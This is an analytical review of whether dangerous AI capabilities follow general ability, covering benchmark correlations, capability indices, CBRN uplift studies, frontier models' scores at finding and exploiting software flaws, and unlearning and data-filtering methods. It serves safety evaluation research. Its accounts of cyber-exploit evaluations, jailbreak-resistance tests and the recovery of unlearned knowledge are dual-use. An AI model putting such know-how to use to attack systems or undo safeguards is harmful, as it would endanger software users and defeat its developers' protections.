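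The method doesn't give high correlations for everything. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.285 for one test of social bias, and −0.314 for resistance to human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The correlation for the sycophancy test, which measures whether a model repeats a user's opinion back, was −0.668, meaning more capable models were more sycophantic. A model's tendencies are therefore much less tied to general ability than its knowledge is. This makes the WMDP result more credible, because a flaw in the method that inflated every correlation would have inflated these too.

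The result is still narrow. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include some very small ones, and WMDP mostly tests recall. More training probably exposes a model to more text on every subject, including microbiology, which could raise its WMDP score without improving its reasoning. The correlation may not hold for the virology troubleshooting test or the design tasks, and the novice trial suggests it may not hold for success in laboratory work either.

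### How a capability index is fitted

Principal component analysis works best on a full table, and AI benchmark tables have large gaps. Developers stop running old tests once models score close to 100%, and nobody runs each new test on every old model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for placing all the models on one scale despite these gaps. Its data, 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, fill about a fifth of the table. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

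The method gives each model one number, its ability C, and each test two numbers, its difficulty D and its slope a. The predicted score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where 0 means that the model gets nothing right and 1 means that it gets everything right. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 0.5. The slope determines how quickly scores climb as ability passes that point.

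Suppose a test has slope a = 1 and difficulty D = 1.5. A model with an ability of 1 should score 0.38, and a model with an ability of 2 should score 0.62. On a much easier test, with D = −3 and the same slope, the same two models should score 0.98 and 0.99. Their scores barely differ because the easier test is saturated, even though the gap in ability is the same. An index can keep measuring progress after individual tests saturate, provided someone keeps adding harder ones.

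Nobody observes C, D or a directly, so a fitting procedure estimates them from the scores. It starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, because other models took both of their tests, which puts the tests' difficulties on the same scale.

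The formula doesn't determine a unique scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave each prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. So would doubling all the slopes and halving all the abilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one test, a set of common-sense puzzles called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The distance between two models' abilities is meaningful, even though a single value such as 2 is not. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published ECI uses the same formula but rescales the numbers, and Anthropic scores its own models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, on a version it calls the AECI.

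A single index number for each model predicts its test scores fairly well. The predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on tests with more than 40 scores, and 71% on tests with more than 25. The index also tracked METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human. So the index seems to reflect some of the ability to sustain long work as well as to answer short questions, though most of METR's tasks are far shorter than a research project.

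The formula can also be applied to dangerous-capability tests. A developer could add a virology test as another column and estimate its difficulty and slope. The difference between a model's actual and predicted virology scores would be more informative than the actual score alone. A model that scores close to its prediction is about as good at virology as its general ability would suggest, while one that scores well above it probably has extra skill or knowledge in that field.

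### A second component

Some of the prediction errors of such an index follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and that some did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model's ability, and that they chose one for simplicity.

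Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern with principal component analysis. The first component captures about half the variance and gives positive weight to every test that contributes much to it. The second is only borderline significant compared with random data. It gives positive weight to tests of operating software or completing office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI calls this component "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

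Half the variance is well below the 70% to 90% found in most of the other studies. The difference may be because Epoch AI used only tests created since 2023 and included a broad mix of tasks, such as video games, computer-aided design and office work. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in the table with estimates based on similar models. This could make the tests appear more closely related than they are, so the true share might be even lower.

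The second component matters more for dangerous capabilities than its size suggests. Anthropic put much of its effort into programming and work with software tools, and its models became unusually good at both relative to their mathematics. A developer's priorities can evidently raise one group of abilities relative to the rest. But the difference was fairly small, and it came from adding training in one area, which is not the same as withholding it from another.

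### Eighteen scales instead of one

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for one, two or three factors. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from a list of abilities instead. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowledge of different groups of subjects. Two of the scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, which can make it harder without demanding more thought.

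Each scale starts at 0 and has written descriptions of its levels. A language model uses these descriptions to rate how much of each ability a question requires. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way and ran 15 models on them. They then estimated the level of each ability that a model can usually handle. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities should fail a question that requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, because it falls short on the second ability and its surplus on the third doesn't make up for that.

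An index can't represent that kind of failure, because it reduces the model's abilities to a single score. For example, if the chemist at the methanol plant can't run a test reactor, being twice as good at logic won't help her make the catalyst last longer, at least until she finds someone to run the reactor for her.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while logical and quantitative reasoning rose in models trained to work through a problem at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. Developers therefore improve knowledge and reasoning by different means, even if both have risen over time. This is probably the best evidence here that the distinction between knowing facts and reasoning is real in models.

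The ADeLe Team has since argued that studies in the style of Burnell and colleagues are bound to disagree. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the models differ in it, so it misses any ability that all or none of a generation's models have. Psychologists can reuse their results for decades because the structure of people's abilities is fairly stable, but developers replace the population of AI models every few months. The team also objects that the usual tests cover too little, with Epoch AI's analysis relying mostly on reasoning and mathematics, and that ECI values shift as models and tests are added.

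The first of these objections seems right, and it applies directly to dangerous capabilities. If no current model could design a working new virus, all models would score the same on a test of that skill, and factor analysis could not show how the skill relates to general ability. Factor analysis would therefore be least informative about the capability that CB-2 is meant to catch, until some models acquired it.

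The case for 18 separate abilities is less secure. Zhou and colleagues chose the scales in advance, so the number 18 isn't a finding about models. The scales also correlate moderately with one another, so a general factor may underlie them. The best support for the scales is practical, since their ratings predicted which questions GPT-4o would get right, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks left out of the fitting. An index isn't designed to predict results on single questions, so the two approaches partly address different problems. The team is also promoting its own method, and the 15 models it tested are now old.

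### Uplift that differed between fields

A July 2026 study seems at first to be direct evidence against a single dimension. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested one pre-release model for uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 500 people with little training wrote plans for a hypothetical attack. Some had the model, and others had only public tools such as a search engine. Another group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

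The study called uplift "material" only if, on at least one measure, the model improved both new and revised plans by at least a tenth of the scale and both improvements were statistically significant. Only the radiological field met this standard. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the non-scientific parts of their plans but gave no detectable scientific uplift. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields.

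Expert-level advice did not guarantee uplift. Graders rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological field passed. Participants with a search engine may already have been able to find much of the chemistry, or the chemical plans may have lacked something other than good explanations. A test that scored only the model's answers would have given the two fields similar scores.

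Gupta and colleagues conclude that such differences "cannot be predicted from general benchmarks alone", but their study doesn't test that claim. It reports no general benchmark scores and includes only one model, so it can't show whether a generally stronger model would give more uplift in every field.

The results are compatible with a single general ability, because the index formula gives the same model different scores on tests of different difficulty. The radiological task may have been easier to help with. A study would count against a general factor only if it found at least two models whose ranking reversed between fields, with one giving more uplift in chemistry and the other in biology.

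The study does support a more practical point: a model's general score isn't enough to tell in which fields it has become dangerous, because that depends on how hard each field is and on what people can already do without a model. Only a test in the field itself can show this, which is a reason to keep the categories even if one ability drives most of the progress in all of them.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

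Suppose someone surveys a few hundred libraries and finds that those with more chemistry books also have more books on medieval music. The correlation would probably be very high, because big libraries have more of everything. But buying chemistry books doesn't give a library any more books on music. And if one librarian locked the chemistry room, you couldn't tell from the survey how much chemistry a determined reader could still learn from the library's other books.

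Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, argues that the dominant factor in such studies largely reflects model size. When Kearns built size into the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, the fit improved, and the remaining abilities predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately. Ren and colleagues' data are consistent with this argument, since WMDP biology scores had a correlation of 0.911 with training compute, slightly higher than their correlation with the general score. Their data can't show whether general ability improves a model's performance in biology or more training improves both.

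This doesn't rule out a real general ability. A larger model may be better at biology because its size makes it a better reasoner. Krakauer borrows a distinction from psychology between a general factor as a statistical summary, which nobody disputes, and as a single capacity inside the model that produces the scores, which is a much stronger claim. Krakauer adds that models are worse subjects than people for this kind of study because they learn from overlapping text, each is built to improve on the last, and developers work towards the same public tests.

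Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance everywhere, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for safety. In a contingent world, a developer who never did the work for virology would get a model that was bad at it. In a deep world, the model would be good at virology anyway, or would become good once it had the facts.

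Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training as somewhat stronger evidence. The answer is probably a mixture that varies by ability. Recall of a particular virus's properties is presumably close to contingent, since a model can't recall a fact it has never been given. Noticing that a data set doesn't apply to a problem is probably much closer to deep.

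### Why the sample matters

The size of the correlation also depends on which models are in the table. For example, each of two test scores might be the sum of a general ability and a separate ability that matters only for that test. If general ability has a variance of 4 across the models and each separate ability has a variance of 1, the correlation between the tests is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the table includes only models that are close in general ability, so that the variance of general ability falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2, although the tests and each model's abilities are the same as before.

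Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which have been measured for models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Rankings can differ more when a test covers only models released since December 2024.

Krakauer found something similar when he split the models by release date. On four tests, the first component captured 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained for reasoning had begun to specialise. That may be right, but eight models in the first group and four in the second are too few to confirm a second factor. Recent models' scores are also bunched near the top of some of these tests, which alone could weaken the correlations.

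A developer deciding about a new model usually needs to know whether it is more dangerous than another model of similar general ability, such as whether Opus 5 is more dangerous than Mythos 5. A correlation of 0.87 from a mixed group of older models is little help with that comparison. Differences in training, or in how well a model manages a long project, can easily outweigh a small difference in general ability, as the two models' protein-design runs suggest.

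### Holding one field back

The most serious limit of these correlations is that they depend partly on how developers choose to build their models. Most developers let their models learn biology along with everything else. If half of them had removed it, the correlation between WMDP scores and general ability would have been far lower, without any change in what reasoning can do.

Suppose the illustrative test with a = 1 and D = 1.5 covers virology, and a model with an ability of 2 has learned no virology. The formula still predicts a score of 0.62, but the model might score 0.30, just above the 0.25 expected from guessing on a four-option test. This low score would barely change the model's index value, which also depends on dozens of other tests, so anyone who relied on the index would overestimate the model's knowledge of virology. The virology score would show that the model lacked the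 facts, but not whether it could work them out or use them if a user supplied a textbook.

Existing data contain a few hints that developers can change one ability without changing others in the same way. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning tasks and worse at plain text prediction. Amazon, whose researchers led the July 2026 study, responded to the radiological result by adding targeted training data and updating its content filter. A retest no longer showed material uplift, but the study doesn't report whether the model had lost the ability or had only learned to decline.

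Only an experiment can distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher would need to train two versions of a model, one without material from a particular field, and keep them as similar as possible otherwise. Both versions would then be tested inside and outside that field, with and without access to the missing material.

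## Can a model become good at cyberattack without being trained for it?

Anthropic's 2026 models come fairly close to such an experiment, though not by design. Anthropic says it deliberately left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, yet Opus 5 was much better at cyberattack than its predecessor. It found software flaws about as often as Mythos 5, which has nearly the same score on Anthropic's capability index, but was clearly worse at turning them into working attacks. A model can therefore probably learn much of cyberattack without deliberate practice. It is much less clear whether the lack of practice caused the remaining gap with Mythos 5.

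Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Suppose a photo viewer crashes whenever it opens a certain damaged picture. Someone who notices the crash has found a flaw, which security researchers call a vulnerability. An exploit would be a picture that makes the viewer run an attacker's program instead of crashing. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often repair a flaw without exploiting it.

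### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair important software before others had a similar tool. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) compares it with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times.

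Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to have these skills. They described the skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and added that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. This explanation is plausible, but the scores can't confirm it, because Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview presumably differed in several ways, such as size and amount of training, any of which might have contributed.

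Later that month, Anthropic said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the same skills while training Opus 4.7, a less capable model for general use. This means it tried to lower those skills without lowering the model's other abilities. Opus 4.7 still had considerable cyber ability. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it passed an average of 48.6% of the expert-level cyber tasks set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.5 71.4%. Without scores for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction, these figures don't show how much the attempt lowered its score, if at all.

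According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, Anthropic intentionally avoided training two general-use models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks. The company made a similar statement about Sonnet 5, a less capable model it released between them.

The statements about Mythos Preview and Opus 5 sound alike but make different claims, and the difference matters when comparing the two models' scores. If Anthropic didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software, some of the programming exercises in its training could still have involved security. If Anthropic intentionally avoided cyber tasks for Opus 5, it presumably looked for such exercises and left them out.

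### How unusual Mythos Preview was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index like the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval would be a noticeable jump, so Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated the model's skill at exploitation.

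The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program that its maintainers had already examined with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

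Anthropic places its Mythos models above the earlier trend on its general index, the AECI, so the seven-month jump in cyber skill came with a rise in general ability. Carlini and colleagues' explanation predicts this, but it would also happen if Anthropic had simply built a larger model that learned more about everything, including security.

Epoch AI reports that an early snapshot of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 on cyber tests, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. The two snapshots are presumably the same size, which suggests that size doesn't fully explain the model's skill and that much of the skill came from later training. The scores don't show what that training contained.

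### Scores for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Opus 5 is a better comparison because Anthropic has described what it left out of the model's training and published results on several tests. It ran all of these tests with the models' safeguards off.

In OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, the model searches for flaws from about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, without hints about where the flaws are. Any serious crash counts as a find, and only full control of the program earns the top score. In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives known crashes and has 250 attempts to build an exploit in a copy of part of the browser that lacks some of its usual defences. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, with defences switched on. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, consists of simulated attacks in which each stage depends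 on earlier ones.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any find | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, attempts with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, nine challenges | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The 61.5% figure differs from the Opus 5 system card, where Anthropic says Opus 4.8 scored on 38.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets. That looks like a slip, because Anthropic had reported 61.5% in June and, in the Sonnet 5 card, gave 38.5% as the share of targets on which Opus 4.8 found nothing. With 38.5%, the ability to find flaws would appear to have doubled between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, when it actually rose by about 18 percentage points.

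Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which Anthropic calls statistically indistinguishable. Anthropic sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130 on this scale, and its best models have gained about 1.3 points a month since then. At that pace, the 95% interval for Opus 5, from 158.0 to 167.3, covers about seven months of progress. Anthropic also used different numbers of tests for the two scores, 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5. The two models are probably close in general ability, but one could be a few months ahead of the other without the index showing it.

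### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws, as measured by OSS-Fuzz, but the test may no longer distinguish the strongest models. Mythos Preview scored 76.7% on it, and in September Anthropic reported 78.7% for Mythos 5.1. All four models scored within about three points of one another, despite very different records at exploitation. If the remaining targets are extremely hard, or the models don't get enough time for them, a model that is excellent at finding flaws would score about the same as one that is merely good.

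Opus 5 was worse at exploitation than Mythos 5 but far better than Opus 4.8. It produced 131 full Firefox exploits, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8, and 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 2. Its ExploitBench total was three-quarters of Mythos 5's. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, these gains came without deliberate training in exploitation, and they are at least as remarkable as the gain in finding flaws.

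In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 made at least partial progress in 172 of its 250 attempts and finished 13% of those. Opus 5 made progress in 218 and finished 60% of those, while Mythos 5 made progress in 225 and finished 98%. These results suggest that Opus 5 can begin an exploit about as reliably as Mythos 5 but has more trouble completing it. Anthropic interprets the partial scores as a sign that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which seems doubtful because the test supplies the crashes.

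### AISI's simulated networks

A real attacker usually needs more than a single exploit, because they have to move through a network of computers. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on three simulated networks and judged them similarly capable. On one that imitates a company's network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six of ten. If the two models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 63% of the time.

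On a similar network with basic defences, Opus 5 got further than any earlier model, reaching step 22 of 23, but it was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. On a simulated industrial plant, Opus 5 completed more steps on average than Mythos 5, but neither finished. Only Mythos Preview has finished it, in three of ten attempts.

The models may have done about equally well on AISI's networks because those networks have common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A model can probably get far by finding and patiently combining these weaknesses, without much of the skill the Firefox test requires. A developer therefore shouldn't treat Opus 5's weaker exploitation as evidence that it would be of little use to an attacker. AISI judged that Opus 5 could attack a small, poorly protected company network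 once it had gained access.

That judgement covers fairly easy conditions. The model starts inside the network with a goal already chosen, and nobody responds when a monitor detects it. CyScenarioBench includes simulated employees and defensive monitoring that responds, and Opus 5 scored 13 points below Mythos 5 on it. The benchmark has only nine challenges, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Epoch AI quotes lower scores from Mythos 5's launch (36.7% for Mythos 5 and 16.6% for Opus 4.8), so the percentages also depend heavily on which version of the test Anthropic ran.

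### What Opus 5 may have practised anyway

A model without deliberate cyber training may still have practised most of the skills that cyberattack requires. Repairing software involves reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it will fail, running it, and tracing crashes back to their causes, which are also the main steps in finding a security flaw.

Building an exploit has less in common with repairing software than finding a flaw does, because a programmer who understands a crash can fix it without building an exploit. If programming skill carries over to cyberattack, a model trained mainly on ordinary software work should improve first at finding flaws and later at completing exploits. Opus 5's results fit this prediction quite well. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest gains over Opus 4.8 were in programming, using a computer and long office tasks.

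This makes Anthropic's phrase about general improvements somewhat ambiguous. The improvement may have come from better reasoning that would help equally in virology, or mostly from better programming. Programming is useful in many jobs, but it is much closer to cyberattack than to laboratory work. The results are good evidence that a developer who builds an excellent programming assistant can't expect it to stay poor at cyberattack, but weaker evidence that a model would become good at designing biological agents without having learned biology.

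Sonnet 5's results suggest that general progress doesn't raise every cyber score. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 found flaws on 54.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, up from 31.6% for Sonnet 4.6. But on CyberGym, where a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Sonnet 5 scored 52.7%, down from 65.2%. Neither model produced a full Firefox exploit in 250 attempts. Anthropic still judged Sonnet 5 stronger at cyber tasks overall, which seems reasonable, but a developer who had run only CyberGym would have concluded the opposite.

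Opus 5 probably also learned a great deal about security from textbooks, vulnerability reports and accounts of past attacks, even if Anthropic never trained it to break into systems. Leaving out that training is a much smaller step than removing the knowledge from the data. Anthropic describes the data as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It mentions removing duplicates and filtering, but not removing writing about security. The synthetic data could also have contributed if a model with strong cyber skills wrote part of it, but Anthropic doesn't name the models it used.

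Opus 5's training data may also have included public descriptions of the Firefox flaws used in the test, since Mozilla had repaired them by early April 2026 and the data runs to May. Memorization can't explain all of the improvement, though, because Opus 5 still scored about nine points higher than Opus 4.8 on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios Irregular wrote from scratch and keeps private.

### Why Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5

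Opus 5's lack of cyber practice doesn't seem to explain the gap in exploitation, because Anthropic says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills either, and Mythos Preview did better on two of three tests. It produced a full exploit in 70.8% of its Firefox attempts, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and 12 complete exploits on OSS-Fuzz, compared with 4. Opus 5 was slightly ahead only on ExploitBench, where it completed an average of 10.1 of the 16 steps towards a full exploit, compared with 9.9.

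Mythos Preview's training may have included some security exercises that Anthropic did not count as explicit cyber training. If Opus 5's training left them out, that could still explain much of the gap. If the two statements mean the same thing in practice, something else must have made Mythos Preview better.

In the training and cyber sections of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic describes the data in general terms and doesn't say whether the model practised cyber tasks. The comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may therefore be between a model without cyber practice and one with it, or between two models without it.

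Size is another possible cause. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's parameter count, architecture or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, attributes Fable 5's higher price to its larger size. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 and costs twice as much per token as Opus 5, which is consistent with his explanation but doesn't prove it. A larger model might retain more information about how particular programs behave, which could help more in the last stages of an exploit than in finding the flaw.

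Opus 5 may also be worse than Mythos 5 at long tasks of any kind. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. Similarly, in the protein-design campaign, Opus 5 spent hours checking its work and failed to deliver what Anthropic had asked for. If the same habit hurt it in both fields, the gap in exploitation would be weak evidence about the effect of cyber training.

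A small difference in general ability could produce a large gap in exploitation. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 95% of the time and another 98%. On a two-step task, they succeed 90% and 96% of the time, a difference many tests would barely detect. On a ten-step task, they succeed 60% and 82% of the time. Real exploits don't consist of ten equal and independent steps, but the example shows how two models with the same cyber training could be nearly equal at finding flaws and far apart at exploiting them.

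The results for Mythos 5.1 are consistent with this, although they don't rule out targeted practice. Anthropic describes the model as comparable to or slightly stronger than Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at AI research, but it produced 222 full exploits on ExploitBench, compared with 132 for Mythos 5, and succeeded in 98% of its Firefox attempts. Anthropic doesn't say in the card's training or cyber sections whether this model practised cyber tasks either. In a separate compliance framework, Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of two cyber risk tiers but says it is getting closer to the upper one, which covers fully autonomous attacks with new methods.

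All of this also depends on Anthropic's own description of its training. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests, but they can't inspect the training data to see what the company counted as a cyber task. Anthropic has some interest in saying it didn't train the model to attack software, since that makes the model sound safer to release. But it also reported that leaving out the training had not kept the skills low, which is an inconvenient result for the company. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5's cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvements, but it gave the same explanation in the launch announcement without that qualification.

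Because Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 on some tests, Anthropic gave it cyber filters similar to Fable 5's instead of relying on the omission of cyberattack training to make it safe.

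## Can dangerous knowledge be removed while reasoning ability stays?

Researchers have removed much of a field's factual knowledge from small language models with little measurable loss in other subjects. The removal lasts longest when the model never learns the material, and is much less durable when a developer trains a finished model to forget it. But these models are far weaker than Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and the tests for side effects mostly cover knowledge, reading and common sense. The experiments are therefore good evidence that developers can remove facts, but much weaker evidence that a strong reasoner would keep all of its reasoning ability.

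Every removal method needs a way to sort text into a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which represents what the model should keep.

### Training a finished model to forget

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice test and the best-known unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Newer methods have since outperformed RMU, but researchers still use it as a baseline.

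A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. RMU picks one layer and changes these numbers when the model reads hazardous text, so that the later layers receive nothing useful. It does this with a loss, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The loss has two parts:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

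forget loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

Here h(t) is the layer's list of numbers for token t in the model being changed, and h₀(t) is the same list in an untouched copy. The squared double bars mean squared distance. The researcher draws u, a random direction of length 1, once at the start, and c sets how far along that direction the target lies. The forget loss is small when all hazardous text produces numbers close to this meaningless target, and the retain loss is small when ordinary text produces numbers close to those in the untouched copy.

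Suppose the layer's output had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so that the target is (6, 8). If a hazardous token produces (5, 1), its forget loss is 1² + 7² = 50. If an ordinary token used to produce (2, 3) and now produces (2.1, 2.9), its retain loss is 0.02. With α = 1,200, the value in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), that change adds 24 to the total loss. Training can therefore change the model's response to hazardous text a great deal, while even slight changes in its response to ordinary text add substantially to the loss.

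In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 28% and 29% on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions after RMU, not far above chance. It scored 56.9% on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also reports that RMU can lower WMDP biology scores without greatly lowering MMLU scores. A newer method, in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), removed more dangerous knowledge than RMU and kept slightly more general knowledge, but the models were again small, with about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

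The retain loss protects only the kinds of text in the retain set. Researchers often use Wikipedia articles, few of which contain specialised biology, so a model can keep its general knowledge but lose useful biology missing from the set. Adding harmless text from the same field should help, but it also makes unlearning harder. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* reports that harmful and harmless text from one field activate much the same parts of the model, so RMU's two losses push the same internal values in different directions.

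RMU has no separate protection for reasoning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) adapts the method to models that write out their reasoning and adds two terms to the loss. One suppresses hazardous content in the written reasoning, and the other uses worked mathematics problems to preserve general reasoning. The second term suggests that the designers did not expect the ordinary retain loss to be enough. Mathematics is a sensible choice, but a model could stay good at it and still get worse at judging experimental evidence.

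Researchers have often recovered unlearned knowledge. That isn't very surprising for RMU, which changes weights in only three layers and may leave much of the original knowledge in the others.

### Leaving documents out of the training data

Data filtering avoids this problem because a model never trained on a fact has no stored copy of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some using all the data and some using a filtered version. They wanted models that had little knowledge of the biology in WMDP but were otherwise normal.

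Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a blocklist of terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subjects WMDP covers. More than nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The blocklist check needs little computing power, and the classifier can often make distinctions that the blocklist can't, such as between a virology paper and a food-safety leaflet that mentions the same germs. Because the classifier processes less than a tenth of the documents, it uses less than 1% of the computing power that training needs.

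O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter removed every document that the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% of those in a smaller final batch of higher-quality text. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but used the classifier on the final batch. It removed only 4.96% of that batch, and the researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared.

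Even the classifier removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier finds 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are unwanted. At these rates, in a data set with 1,000 unwanted documents, it would remove 980 of them along with about 1,250 harmless ones.

O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the test as well as the data. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. They also used a separate version with 1,076 questions, where they never show the model the choices together and instead check which answer it assigns the highest probability.

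The filtered models scored near chance on the version without visible choices. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models trained with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The blocklist came from documents released with WMDP, so the filter targeted the same subjects as the test. Filtering would probably work less well against a new threat if the developer had to guess which documents mattered.

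O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss outside biology in tests of 53 academic subjects, reading, and everyday physical and social common sense. They tested high-school and college biology separately, as knowledge the model should keep, and describe the overall effect on general abilities as minor. But they left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. The exclusion makes sense for measuring the filter's accuracy, but a medical researcher would count the loss of ordinary virology as a serious side effect.

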